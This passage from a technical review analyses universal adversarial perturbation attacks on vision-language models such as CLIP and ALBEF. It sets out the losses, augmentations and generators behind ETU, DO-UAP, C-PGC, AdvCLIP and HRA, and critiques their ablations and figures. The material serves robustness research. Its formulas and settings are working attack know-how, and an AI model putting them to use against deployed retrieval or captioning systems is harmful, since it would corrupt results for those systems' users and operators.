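Zhang and colleagues take 100 steps with batches of 16 images and set the step size $\alpha$ to $1.25\,\epsilon/100$. With a cap of 12/255, each step changes a colour value by 0.15 of a brightness level. A value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the cap after 80 steps.

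### Overfitting the surrogate

The attacker wants errors on the victim model but can only measure the loss on the surrogate. If the loss were a linear function of the pixel values, the signs of the gradient would never change, and more steps would only strengthen the same pattern until it reached the limit on pixel changes. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the perturbation grows, so later steps increasingly fit the pattern to the surrogate's responses. A victim with different weights may respond differently. Because each pixel can change only by a limited amount, this fitting can also undo changes that would have worked on both models.

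Zhang and colleagues blame this overfitting for the poor transfer of PGD perturbations. In one experiment, they used CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder as the surrogate and only the image term as the loss. For text retrieval on Flickr30K at R@1, the ASR was 91.90% on the surrogate, 32.82% on CLIP with a ResNet50 encoder and 6.36% on ALBEF.

The gap is consistent with overfitting, but the number of steps was fixed at 100, so it doesn't prove that long optimisation is the cause. The models may instead share few vulnerable directions, and then stopping earlier wouldn't help. Measuring transfer after 10, 30 and 100 steps would show which explanation is right.

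### ETU: cropped perturbations and mixed images

Zhang and colleagues call their method ETU, for Effective and Transferable Universal Adversarial Attack. It adds two measures against overfitting to the basic loop.

One is to train parts of the perturbation as well as the whole. Let $C(\delta)$ be a random region of $\delta$, cropped out and enlarged to the size of the full image. The loss for this region has the same form as before:

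$$L_2=\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i+C(\delta)),f(x_i)\big)+\ell\big(f(x_i+C(\delta)),g(t_i)\big)\Big].$$

The argument for cropping comes from earlier work on classifiers, which linked good transfer to weak interactions between the parts of a perturbation. A pattern that works only through an exact combination of distant pixels is likely to fail on a different network. Cropping prevents this dependence by making each region work by itself. Enlarging the crops may also help because the pattern then has to work at several scales, as it must when the attacker enlarges it for ALBEF or TCL. The experiments don't separate the two effects.

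The other measure, ScMix, alters the training images in two stages. The self-mix stage takes two random crops of an image, enlarges them to full size as $x_i^1$ and $x_i^2$, and blends them. The cross-mix stage then blends the result with another image $x_j$ from the batch:

$$\hat x_i=\eta\,x_i^1+(1-\eta)\,x_i^2,\qquad \tilde x_i=0.8\,\hat x_i+0.2\,x_j .$$

Zhang and colleagues draw a number from a Beta(4, 4) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5, and set the weight $\eta$ to the larger of that number and 1 minus that number. The weight therefore lies between 0.5 and 1 and averages about 0.64, so a typical mixed image is 51% one crop, 29% the other and 20% an unrelated photograph. The low share of the unrelated photograph is meant to keep the original caption roughly valid.

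A third loss adds crops of the perturbation to these mixed images:

$$L_3=\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(f(\tilde x_i+C(\delta)),p_i\big)+\ell\big(f(\tilde x_i+C(\delta)),f(x_i)\big)+\ell\big(f(\tilde x_i+C(\delta)),g(t_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_i=\eta f(x_i^1)+(1-\eta)f(x_i^2)$ mixes the embeddings of the two clean crops in the same proportions as the crops are mixed. ETU maximises $L_1+L_2+L_3$ and pairs each image with several of its captions. Only $L_1$ contains the perturbation in the form the attacker will use.

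To find out what each part contributes, Zhang and colleagues removed the parts in turn. These are the success rates for text retrieval on Flickr30K at R@1, with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate:

| Attack | CLIP ViT-B/16 (surrogate) | CLIP ResNet50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ALBEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image term only | 91.90% | 32.82% | 19.75% | 6.36% |
| Image and caption terms ($L_1$) | 92.02% | 42.53% | 21.84% | 8.86% |
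| $L_1$ plus cropped perturbation ($L_2$) | 88.96% | 46.74% | 22.21% | 10.11% |
| ScMix applied to the whole perturbation | 93.13% | 47.25% | 20.74% | 8.76% |
| Full ETU | 88.47% | 56.83% | 22.58% | 13.14% |

Full ETU, which applies ScMix to crops, has the lowest surrogate score in the table but the highest score on every other model. Applying ScMix to the whole perturbation gives the highest surrogate score, 93.13%, but only 8.76% on ALBEF. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more varied data lets the whole pattern overfit the surrogate, and that this overfitting matters less for victims trained with the same objective, such as other CLIP models.

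Their explanation fits these figures better than those for other surrogates. With ALBEF as the surrogate, applying ScMix to the whole perturbation lowered the ASR from 82.33% with $L_1$ alone to 74.87% on ALBEF itself, and from 25.29% to 18.65% on TCL. An overfitted perturbation should do well on its own surrogate, so this one was probably just weaker.

ETU's gains also depend heavily on the victim model. Compared with $L_1$ alone, the full method adds 14 percentage points on CLIP ResNet50 but less than one on CLIP ViT-B/32. On ALBEF it reaches 13.14%, about 1.5 times what the plain loop achieves but still low, and at R@10 the figure is 3.30%. For TCL, the paper prints the same ten R@1 figures on Flickr30K for two surrogates, ViT-B/16 and ResNet50, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying error.

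ScMix also did better than other ways of varying the images. On MSCOCO with CLIP ResNet50 as the victim, the ASR was 78.55% with ScMix, 75.56% with Admix (an existing method of mixing in other images), 73.85% with self-mix alone and 68.38% with scale-invariant augmentation. Without augmentation, it was 71.27%. Scale-invariant augmentation therefore appears to have weakened the attack, while mixing in a different image improved on self-mix alone.

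### Training on the test images

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their perturbations on the same test sets, as earlier papers on VLP models had done. Those papers studied sample-specific attacks, for which this is unavoidable. But a universal perturbation is supposed to work on images the attacker has never seen, and the Flickr30K results don't support the claim that it does, because the perturbations were trained on the images used to test them.

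The claim about unseen models is better supported, because the optimisation did not use the victim models. The MSCOCO results are also better evidence on unseen images, since the pattern was optimised on Flickr30K. On MSCOCO, ETU reached 93.55% on the surrogate, 78.55% on CLIP ResNet50 and 32.43% on ALBEF.

These rates are higher than those on Flickr30K, but that doesn't rule out overfitting to the images, because MSCOCO's test set is larger (5,000 images against 1,000), which makes it easier for a correct match to lose first place. A fair check would split one dataset in half, compute the pattern on one half and compare the results on both. The inflation in ETU's figures may be as small as it was for the classifiers of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who used ten times as many training images, but the paper doesn't show how large it is. It probably affects the ranking of the variants less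 than their absolute scores, because all of them had the same advantage.

### DO-UAP: good results after two passes

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, set out to show that gradient steps on the pixels can match generators, which are networks trained to produce the perturbation. Their method, DO-UAP (for direct optimisation), also replaces one word in every caption. If $t'$ is the altered caption, the attacker maximises

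$$J\big(f(x+\delta),g(t')\big)+\lambda\Big[D\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)+D\big(g(t'),g(t)\big)\Big].$$

$J$ is the model's training loss, which for CLIP is the contrastive loss. $D$ measures the difference between two embeddings by their cosine similarity, and $\lambda$ weights the terms that compare each altered input with its original.

The reason for these extra terms is the modality gap. Because an image and its caption have different embeddings, an altered image can move away from its caption while staying close to the original image. It may then still match other captions of the same photograph. In a test on CLIP ViT-B/16, adding the terms with $\lambda=1$ raised the average ASR over text and image retrieval from 89.79% to 92.78%. This supports using them, but the test didn't vary the gap, so it doesn't show that the gap is why they help.

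Yang and colleagues also vary the brightness of the training images slightly. They reasoned that a badly matched image-caption pair is of little use for training the attack, because the model already gives it a low similarity score, so they looked for changes that make images and captions more similar. Of the five they tried, only a small brightness change raised the average similarity (from 0.4562 to 0.4608), and only it improved the attack (from 92.77% to 94.36%). Among the other four, lower similarity did not always mean a weaker attack. Cropping reduced similarity more than noise or compression did, yet gave a stronger attack than either.

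The size of the steps matters more than the brightness. The average ASR fell from 94.36% with steps of a tenth of the budget to 72.89% with steps of nine tenths. With such large steps, a single batch can undo most of what earlier batches contributed.

DO-UAP uses 30,000 captioned training images, separate from the test images, and goes through them twice. Yang and colleagues compared it with an older generator method called GAP, which they adapted to VLP models, and with the generator of Fang and colleagues. These are averages over six models attacked in the white-box setting on Flickr30K, at R@1, with the time each method took on an A100 graphics processor:

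| Method | Text retrieval | Image retrieval | Hours per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 73.82% | 80.46% | 5.22 |
| Fang and colleagues, 2 passes | 83.74% | 85.66% | 6.71 |
| Fang and colleagues, 40 passes | 88.53% | 90.52% | 134.19 |
| DO-UAP, 2 passes | 93.45% | 93.44% | 5.83 |

Yang and colleagues claim a 23-fold saving in time, but they compare two passes of DO-UAP with 40 passes of the generator of Fang and colleagues. With two passes each, DO-UAP is only 13% faster than that generator, and GAP is faster than both. DO-UAP's real advantage is that it achieves more in the same time, though this depends on the dataset. On MSCOCO, the 40-pass generator was slightly ahead for text retrieval, at 97.14% against 96.18%, and clearly ahead on BLIP, at 95.84% against 88.38%.

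These rates include the effect of the replaced word, and the ablations don't test the image perturbation alone. Captioning gives some idea of the image perturbation's strength, because the model receives no caption as input. A perturbation made on BLIP lowered BLIP's CIDEr score on MSCOCO from 133.3 to 82.4.

DO-UAP transfers well to new images, though somewhat unevenly. Perturbations made on Flickr30K averaged 96.79% for text retrieval on MSCOCO, while those made on MSCOCO averaged 86.20% on Flickr30K. Transfer to other models is weaker. In visual grounding, ALBEF's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 40.7% with a perturbation made on ALBEF itself, but only to 53.3% with one made on TCL and 56.7% with one made on X-VLM. Yang and colleagues name better transfer as their next goal.

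### Captions as decision boundaries

The attacks so far push embeddings apart without checking whether the ranking of captions has changed. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, instead adapt the older idea of crossing decision boundaries. They treat each caption as a class, whose score for image $x$ is the dot product $s_t(x)=g(t)\cdot f(x)$. The boundary between the correct caption $y$ and a wrong caption $w$ lies where the two scores are equal. If the scores changed linearly with the pixels, the shortest step to that boundary would be

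$$r=\frac{s_y(x)-s_w(x)}{\|\nabla s_w(x)-\nabla s_y(x)\|_2^2}\,\big(\nabla s_w(x)-\nabla s_y(x)\big).$$

For example, if the correct caption leads by 0.1, and the lead shrinks by 0.02 for each unit moved in the best direction, the boundary is 5 units away.

Crossing one boundary may only push the correct caption down to second place. Zheng and colleagues therefore pick the ten wrong captions most similar to the image. They repeat the step, each time towards the nearest boundary not yet crossed, until all ten outrank the correct caption. They overshoot by 2%, add the result to the universal perturbation and go on to the next image. Choosing the ten captions by similarity saves them from computing a gradient for each of 5,000 captions.

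In image retrieval, the model ranks images by how well they match a given caption. The attacker can't easily make small changes to words, so the method changes the images until the wrong ones score higher for the caption than the right ones.

On CLIP ViT-B/16, a patch optimised only against text retrieval lowered text-retrieval R@1 on Flickr30K from 82.20% to 1.60%, but image-retrieval R@1 only from 62.12% to 25.92%. A patch optimised only against image retrieval lowered both below 0.1%. The difference between the two versions was much smaller on the other two CLIP models. Zheng and colleagues explain that an attack on text retrieval can move all images away from their captions without changing the order of the images. A shift common to all images would have this effect. The paper's appendix swaps the abbreviations for the two versions, so matching the figures to the procedures relies on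 the explanation in the main text.

The method needs only 1,000 training images with their 5,000 captions, and the test images are separate. It can produce a patch of 38 × 38 pixels, about 3% of the image, or global noise over the whole image. For CLIP ViT-B/16 and the version aimed at image retrieval, these are the R@1 scores that remained on Flickr30K:

| Perturbation | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
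|---|---|---|
| None | 82.20% | 62.12% |
| Global noise, at most 10/255 per colour value | 38.80% | 9.40% |
| Global noise, Euclidean length at most 2,000 | 36.00% | 8.36% |
| Patch | 0.00% | 0.08% |

With 1,000 test images, random guessing would put the right image first 0.1% of the time, so the patch leaves CLIP essentially unable to retrieve the right image. Zheng and colleagues suggest that global noise does worse partly because it pushes some pixels outside the valid range, and the resulting clipping differs between images. A simpler reason is that the patch's pixels can take any colour, which allows a change with a Euclidean length of up to about 16,800 on the scale from 0 to 255, while noise capped at 10/255 can't exceed about 3,900. The table therefore doesn't show that patches are more effective than global noise at equal strength, and a person would notice the patch immediately.

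Zheng and colleagues' method is slow even though it uses few images. Going through the 1,000 images 50 times took about 18 hours on a consumer graphics card (an RTX 4090), though it needed only 2.4 gigabytes of memory. DO-UAP took 3.8 hours for the same CLIP model and processed more images in total, but it ran on a more powerful processor. Zheng and colleagues process images one at a time and may need many gradients for each, whereas PGD computes one gradient for a whole batch.

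They also tested global noise on BEiT-3, a larger model. Noise made on a version fine-tuned on MSCOCO lowered that version's text-retrieval R@1 on MSCOCO from 78.98% to 17.72%. The same noise lowered R@1 from 96.30% to 56.60% on a version fine-tuned and tested on Flickr30K. Both versions were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, so the second test is easier than transfer to an unrelated model.

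### Different roles for image and text

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models*, attribute poor transfer to the choice of objective. They criticise attacks that treat image and text symmetrically, and attacks that compare whole distributions and overlook how particular images relate to particular texts. DO-UAP seems to be an example of the first kind, because it applies the same distance measure to images and text. ETU seems to be an example of the second, because it uses KL divergence.

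There are good reasons to doubt that images and texts are interchangeable here. An attacker can change pixels gradually but must replace words outright. The data are also uneven, with about five captions for each image but one image for each caption. Zheng and colleagues point out that training therefore pulls an image's captions towards that image and so, indirectly, towards each other, while nothing comparable groups the images.

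ARG-Attack, by Ye and colleagues, combines three losses. A cosine loss changes the direction of the altered image's embedding. A centre shift loss draws the embeddings of altered images towards a shared centre, a result that the dominant-feature explanation predicts. A relational polarity loss disrupts the matches between images and texts. None of them uses the surrogate's own training loss, which might tie the perturbation to that one model. The updates resemble those of Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step for each value according to its past gradients.

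Ye and colleagues report white-box results similar to those of earlier methods and significantly better transfer to other models. Better transfer alone wouldn't confirm their argument about asymmetry, since the new losses and the new updates could each contribute. The most direct test would compare ARG-Attack with a version that makes the same losses symmetric and keeps the same updates.

### Where the ablations agree

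With CLIP as the surrogate, attacks work better when they move the image away from both its original and its caption. Zhang and colleagues found this when they added the caption term to an image-only loss, and Yang and colleagues when they added distance from the original to a caption-only loss. But this doesn't hold for every surrogate. When Zhang and colleagues used TCL, adding the caption term slightly raised the ASR for text retrieval on TCL itself, from 92.01% to 92.43% on MSCOCO, but lowered all twelve R@1 figures for the other six models on that dataset. On ALBEF, for instance, the ASR for text retrieval fell from 43.57% to 38.70%. Their conclusion that attacks must take the relation between image and text into account is therefore too general.

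Maximising distance may not be the best objective. When Fang and colleagues compared losses for their generator, a contrastive loss consistently did better than losses that increase the cosine or squared distance between matched images and texts. The contrastive loss also pulls the altered image towards texts that don't describe it. This makes sense for retrieval, where the attack succeeds once a wrong caption outranks the right one, however far the embedding has moved.

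The ablations also show that success on the surrogate is a poor guide for choosing settings. Cropping the perturbation in ETU lowered the ASR on the surrogate from 92.02% to 88.96%, but raised it on every other model except CLIP ViT-L/14. Yang and colleagues chose brightness over noise, compression and cropping by comparing success rates on the model they were attacking. They cropped the images, not the perturbation, so their result doesn't contradict ETU's, but some of the changes they rejected might have improved transfer. An attacker who cares about unseen models would do better to tune the method on a third model that is neither the surrogate nor the victim.

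## Training a generator, and changing the caption as well

The methods described so far adjust the perturbation's pixel values directly. An attacker can instead train a neural network, called a generator, to produce the perturbation. Fang and colleagues trained a generator and also changed the caption, so their success rates are hard to compare with those of image-only attacks such as ETU.

### Adjusting weights instead of pixels

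A generator $G$ with weights $w$ turns a small block of random numbers $z$ into a pattern the size of an image. The attacker draws $z$ once and keeps it, so the pattern $\delta=G_w(z)$ can change only through the weights. The chain rule gives their gradient:

$$\nabla_w L=\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial w}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_\delta L .$$

The last factor is the gradient that PGD uses to change the pixels directly. An attacker using a generator passes this gradient back through the generator and adjusts its weights, each of which influences many pixels. After training, the attacker saves $\delta$ and no longer needs the generator.

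Fang and colleagues found that GAP, the older generator method, beat both the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and a PGD version of it when the surrogate was ALBEF or BLIP. They attribute this to generators' ability to model distributions, but a generator with a fixed input produces a single pattern, so it has no distribution of patterns to model. A likelier explanation is that the network makes some patterns easier to produce than others. Its layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which favours regular textures over isolated pixel changes, and such textures may depend less on the details of one surrogate.

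That explanation is a guess, and the generator's advantage is in doubt. Yang and colleagues later got higher white-box averages on Flickr30K by optimising the perturbation directly than by training a generator. Ye and colleagues write that both kinds of attack often transfer poorly to unseen models, and their own method uses direct optimisation.

### AdvCLIP and its patch

AdvCLIP, from August 2023, was an early use of a generator against CLIP. Zhou and colleagues feed it fixed noise and paste the output into a corner of each image:

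$$\tilde x = x\odot(1-m)+G_w(z)\odot m .$$

The mask $m$ is a grid of zeros with ones where the patch goes, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The patch replaces the pixels underneath it, whereas the perturbations in the previous section mostly add to them.

The generator minimises a weighted sum of four losses. One of them, the adversarial loss, is a contrastive loss with its sign reversed, so it makes the patched image less similar to its clean version and to its caption, relative to the other images and captions in the batch. Zhou and colleagues argue that this may not be enough, because a picture of a dog might move so far that a classifier labels it a cat, but still lie closer to the texts about dogs than to any others.

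They therefore add a topology loss, which disturbs the relations between neighbouring images. For each item $j$, they turn its cosine distances $d_{ij}$ to the other items into probabilities of being its neighbour:

$$p_{i|j}=\frac{2-(d_{ij}-\rho_j)}{\sum_{k\neq j}\big(2-(d_{jk}-\rho_j)\big)},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the distance from $j$ to its nearest neighbour. If three other images lie at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, the numerators are 2, 1.7 and 1, and the probabilities about 43%, 36% and 21%. The generator tries to make these probabilities for patched images differ as much as possible from those for clean images and for captions. A common shift of all embeddings would tend to leave the order of neighbours intact, so the topology loss asks for a different kind of damage.

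The remaining two losses are meant to keep the patch inconspicuous. One penalises the size of the change. The other comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell patched images from clean ones while the generator learns to fool it. Zhou and colleagues report that the attack performed poorly with the adversarial loss alone and much better when they combined it with the topology loss.

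AdvCLIP's quasi-black-box setting assumes that the attacker knows which CLIP encoder the victim model is built on. Training further layers on top of the encoder can move the boundaries between classes, so Zhou and colleagues try to push images far beyond the boundary of their original class. A patch made using NUS-WIDE images lowers mean average precision, averaged over four datasets and both directions of retrieval, by 64.6 points for ViT-B/16, 47.7 for ResNet50, 38.8 for ViT-B/32, 30.5 for ResNet101 and 27.0 for ViT-L/14. The most and least vulnerable of the five encoders are both transformers, so these averages don't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that transformers are easier to attack than ResNets.

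They also observe that a patch doesn't always work best on the dataset used to make it. On ResNet50, the patch made with NUS-WIDE lowered the score by 62.8 points on Pascal-Sentence but by only 31.1 on NUS-WIDE. However, the drop can't exceed the score before the attack, which differs between datasets, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the patch suits each one.

The comparison between AdvCLIP and other attacks has a similar problem. On Pascal-Sentence with ResNet50, AdvCLIP lowered the text-retrieval score by 67 points, while five universal attacks designed for image models lowered it by at most 8. But those five add faint noise, while AdvCLIP uses a visible patch, which can change the pixels it covers far more. Adv-Patch, an earlier patch attack, is a fairer comparison, and it lowered the score by 30 points, less than half of AdvCLIP's drop.

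### C-PGC: contrastive training in reverse

Fang and colleagues drop the assumption that the victim shares the surrogate's encoder. They also return to faint noise over the whole image. Their generator, C-PGC (Contrastive-training Perturbation Generator with Cross-modal conditions), starts from a 3 × 3 block of noise, which a series of layers enlarges to the size of an image. Among these layers they insert cross-attention, the device that fusion models such as ALBEF use to combine image and text. It computes

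$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\Big)V,\qquad Q=hW_q,\quad K=e_tW_k,\quad V=e_tW_v .$$

Here $h$ stands for the generator's intermediate values and $e_t$ for caption embeddings from the surrogate. The three $W$ matrices are learned. The softmax converts the match between $Q$ and $K$ into weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to output a weighted average of the rows of $V$. If an image has several captions, Fang and colleagues average the captions' embeddings.

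A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works across images, but in this design the captions of the current image influence the generator's output, so the pattern differs from image to image during training. To get a single pattern, the pseudocode by Fang and colleagues returns the one from the last training round, which the attacker then adds to every image. The captions therefore guide the training, but the final pattern also depends partly on which captions came last.

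The main loss turns CLIP's training method against the models. In contrastive learning, positives are the items that training pulls towards an example, and negatives are those it pushes away. CLIP's training treats an image's own caption as the positive. C-PGC makes the image's own captions $t_1,\dots,t_M$ the negatives. For positives, it draws a random batch of caption sets and picks the set $t'_1,\dots,t'_K$ whose embeddings lie farthest from the clean image. The loss is

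$$L_{CL}=\log\frac{\sum_{i,j}s(v_i+\delta,t_j)}{\sum_{i,j}s(v_i+\delta,t_j)+\sum_{i,j}s(v_i+\delta,t'_j)},\qquad s(v,t)=e^{\operatorname{sim}(v,t)/\tau}.$$

The $v_i$ are copies of the image at several sizes with random noise added, sim is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The fraction is the share of the total weight on the true captions, and training minimizes it.

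In a made-up case, one true caption has a similarity of 0.3 to the image and one distant caption has a similarity of 0, so the true caption has 95% of the weight. Lowering the true caption's similarity to 0.1 cuts its weight to 73%, and so does raising the distant caption's similarity to 0.2. The attack can therefore make progress by pushing the image away from its own captions, pulling it towards captions that don't fit, or both.

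A distance loss pushes the altered image away from the original as well:

$$L_{Dis}=-\sum_{i,j}\big\|f(v_i^{adv})-f(v_j)\big\|_2 ,$$

where $v_i^{adv}$ are rescaled and noisy copies of the altered image. The generator minimises $L_{CL}+\lambda L_{Dis}$, and $\lambda=0.1$ worked best.

### One word for every caption

A second generator attacks the text. It is designed like the first, but its cross-attention uses image embeddings instead of caption embeddings. The negatives come from the caption's own image, and the positives come from the farthest image in a random batch. The generator outputs an embedding, which Fang and colleagues convert into a single word from the model's vocabulary and put into every caption.

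The attack uses the same replacement word for every caption but chooses its position separately for each one. It masks the caption's words one at a time, measures how far the embedding moves, and replaces the word whose masking moves it most. This requires running a text encoder several times for every new caption, whereas the image perturbation only has to be added to the image.

Replacing the most important word may also change which answer is correct. If someone searches for a dog on a beach and the attack removes "dog", even a perfect model would have trouble finding the photograph. In one of Fang and colleagues' grounding examples, the attack changes a phrase about a suitcase with nothing on it to one about a suitcase with something on it, so the model ought to pick a different region. Part of the measured success therefore comes from a loss of information in the text, which no improvement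 to the model could repair.

Fang and colleagues measured how much the sentences change by comparing 5,000 original and altered captions using BERTScore, which rates the similarity of two sentences by the embeddings of their words. With ALBEF as the surrogate, C-PGC scored 0.875, against 0.852 for SGA and 0.846 for Co-Attack, two sample-specific attacks that choose a new word for each caption. So the universal word distorts captions somewhat less than the words chosen by these two attacks. The score doesn't measure how often the altered caption still describes its photograph.

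The attacker also needs more access. In image retrieval, the caption is the user's query, so the full attack has to change both the query and the images being searched. Someone who uploads images to a website can alter them and perhaps their captions, but not what other people type into the search box.

### Retrieval results and ablations

For the retrieval tests, Fang and colleagues trained on 30,000 images with their captions, capped the image perturbation at 12/255 and allowed one word to be changed. In the white-box setting, the success rate at R@1 averaged above 90% over both datasets.

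C-PGC's transfer to other models varied a lot. With ALBEF as the surrogate and Flickr30K as the dataset, its ASR for text retrieval on TCL was 62.11% at R@1, about twice ETU's 29.92%. It also led at R@5, with 41.84% against 14.41%, so it often pushed correct captions out of the top five and not just out of first place. On X-VLM, however, its ASR was only 20.53% at R@1 and 6.90% at R@5.

To see what each part of the method contributes, Fang and colleagues removed or replaced the parts in turn. They also tried simply maximising the squared distance between matched images and texts. These are the success rates for text retrieval on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the surrogate:

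| Variant of C-PGC | ALBEF (surrogate) | TCL | X-VLM | CLIP-ViT | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.13% | 62.11% | 20.53% | 43.10% | 44.79% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 76.46% | 34.99% | 14.33% | 42.98% | 27.13% |
| Without the distance loss | 79.54% | 56.52% | 20.24% | 39.78% | 42.43% |
| Random captions as positives | 61.87% | 43.69% | 19.51% | 40.33% | 39.43% |
| Without cross-attention | 85.18% | 45.76% | 15.24% | 39.29% | 32.39% |
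| Squared distance as the only loss | 12.02% | 14.39% | 11.41% | 37.32% | 19.66% |

The contrastive loss matters most for transfer, where removing it lowers the rate on TCL from 62.11% to 34.99%. The choice of positives matters most on the surrogate, where using random captions instead of the farthest ones lowers the white-box rate from 90.13% to 61.87%. This is worse than using no contrastive loss, although on TCL random captions are still better than none. Perhaps random captions pull different images in unrelated directions, and these pulls largely cancel out in a perturbation that all images share. The farthest captions may be similar for many images, since a caption unlike one everyday photograph is probably unlike others too.

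Cross-attention also helps more on TCL (16 percentage points) than on ALBEF (5). Fang and colleagues report an average benefit of 9.78 points across both directions of retrieval. Just over a quarter of that comes from one result, a drop from 72.51% to 40.64% for image retrieval on the ResNet version of CLIP. In every other variant, the attack harms image retrieval on that model much more than text retrieval, so the 40.64% may be a misprint. Without it, the average benefit is about 7.8 points.

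When Fang and colleagues added the distance loss to squared distance, the ASR rose from 12.02% to 81.09% on ALBEF and from 14.39% to 48.76% on TCL. The weak result for squared distance alone therefore doesn't mean that the contrastive loss is indispensable, though the full method still scores 9 and 13 points higher. Their comparison also has a row for the contrastive loss alone, but nine of its twelve figures match those of the variant without that loss, so the ablation above is safer to rely on.

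Some of the baseline figures have a similar fault. In the MSCOCO results that Fang and colleagues published, the GAP rows for two surrogates, BLIP and the ResNet version of CLIP, are identical to the Flickr30K rows. Two datasets would not produce the same 24 numbers. An earlier version of the paper gives much higher MSCOCO figures for GAP: 73.46% instead of 47.21% for text retrieval on BLIP itself, and 90.34% instead of 73.18% on the CLIP model. With those figures, C-PGC's lead over GAP shrinks from 44 to 18 points on BLIP and from 22 to 4 on CLIP.

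### How much of the effect comes from the word

C-PGC changes both the image and the caption, while ETU changes only the image. The gap in their results could therefore come from a better image perturbation, the extra word in the caption, or both.

In the table above, the success rate on ALBEF rises from 12% with the worst variant to 90% with the best, but on CLIP-ViT it rises only from 37% to 43%. The worst variant's image pattern hardly affects ALBEF, the model it was made on, so it alone is unlikely to disrupt an unrelated model three times as often. The simplest explanation is that all the variants kept the changed word, and that this word accounts for much of the success rate on CLIP. This is an inference. Fang and colleagues describe the variants as their method with different loss functions, which suggests that both the image and the caption were changed, but they don't say so.

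The word probably doesn't fully explain the 37%, because CLIP-ViT is also sensitive to image noise in general. GAP patterns made on ALBEF, TCL, X-VLM and BLIP make it fail on between 20% and 25% of the Flickr30K text retrievals it otherwise gets right. The 37% may combine a roughly constant drop from any pattern at this strength with a further drop from the word. Either way, the better loss functions add only about six points on CLIP-ViT.

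A result from Fang and colleagues' defence tests is consistent with this. Smoothing the images cut the ASR on ALBEF from 90.13% to 29.09%, but left it at 42.98% on CLIP-ViT.

In one case, text retrieval on MSCOCO with CLIP-ViT as the surrogate and the ResNet version of CLIP as the victim, ETU slightly outperformed C-PGC, by 82.07% to 81.58%. At R@10, ETU led by 67.70% to 64.04%. C-PGC also changed a word in the caption and ETU didn't, so ETU's image perturbation is probably stronger in this direction. In the opposite direction, from the ResNet version to CLIP-ViT, C-PGC led by 66.04% to 34.99% at R@1, though the changed word may account for part of that lead.

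Fang and colleagues also measured how much the distance between matched images and captions grows under attack. With ALBEF as the surrogate, the distance on ALBEF grew by 8.83% under C-PGC and 8.70% under ETU (the published numbers are almost certainly percentages). On TCL, it grew by 14.95% and 8.02%. The C-PGC figures are calculated with the altered caption, so we can't tell from them whether the image perturbation accounts for the difference on TCL. They do show that a small increase in distance can ruin retrieval, since an increase of less than 9% on ALBEF accompanied a success rate of 90%.

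### The hierarchical refinement attack

*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, a January 2026 paper from the three researchers behind ETU, still uses an adversarial word in the caption but drops the generator. Its hierarchical refinement attack (HRA) optimises the pixels directly, with the same kind of loss as ETU's $L_1$ and ETU's way of varying the training images. The new part on the image side is the direction of each step.

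Ordinary momentum adds part of the previous gradient to the current one, so that a single unusual batch can't send the perturbation off course. HRA adds an estimate of future gradients as well:

$$\tilde g = g+\gamma_1\,g_{\text{past}}+\gamma_2\,g_{\text{future}},\qquad \gamma_1=0.9,\quad \gamma_2=0.1 .$$

To obtain $g_{\text{future}}$, the attack looks a few steps ahead on the same batch and averages the gradients from those steps. It then updates the actual perturbation by the sign of $\tilde g$. This is meant to avoid directions that help at first but soon stop helping. The paper's pseudocode subtracts the future gradient instead of adding it, which would steer the perturbation away from the predicted direction. The explanation in the text fits adding it.

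Looking ahead two steps, as the researchers recommend, increased training time from 229 seconds to 553. That is still much less than the hours it takes to train Fang and colleagues' generator.

HRA chooses its word by ranking candidates from the training captions. It masks each word of a caption and measures how far the masked caption departs from the original caption and from the image. The most important words in each caption become candidates. HRA then inserts each candidate into other captions at random, measures the change in meaning and keeps the word with the greatest overall effect. Choosing among real words avoids a weakness of C-PGC, whose generator may produce an embedding that no real word matches closely.

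There are two versions. HRA-imp replaces the most important word of each caption, as C-PGC does, while HRA-ran replaces a random one and so needs no encoder at attack time. These are the success rates for text retrieval on Flickr30K at R@1, with ALBEF as the surrogate:

| Attack | ALBEF (surrogate) | TCL | CLIP ResNet50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETU (image only) | 83.00% | 32.98% | 26.56% | 10.06% | 13.01% |
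| C-PGC | 84.36% | 43.94% | 44.32% | 29.69% | 30.55% |
| HRA-ran | 88.01% | 55.85% | 53.26% | 30.92% | 32.64% |
| HRA-imp | 91.76% | 65.12% | 60.28% | 40.98% | 41.10% |

HRA-imp leads on every model, but its margin over C-PGC depends on whose figures are used. On TCL, C-PGC scores 43.94% in the new tests and 62.11% in those of Fang and colleagues, so HRA-imp leads by 21 points or by 3. The new tests don't always produce lower scores for C-PGC. When the attack is transferred from a CLIP model with a ViT encoder to TCL, it scores 43.84%, compared with the 25.05% that Fang and colleagues reported. The two groups' set-ups evidently differ, so a lead of a few points between their papers means little.

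In HRA's ablation, the look-ahead helped more on some victim models than on others. With CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the ASR for text retrieval on ViT-L/14 was 39.26% without momentum, 59.83% with ordinary momentum and 61.84% with future gradients added. Ordinary momentum also brought most of the gain on ViT-B/32. On ResNet101, the future gradients contributed more, raising the ASR from 70.85% to 77.39%. Across all six victim models, they improved on ordinary momentum by an average of about 4 points.

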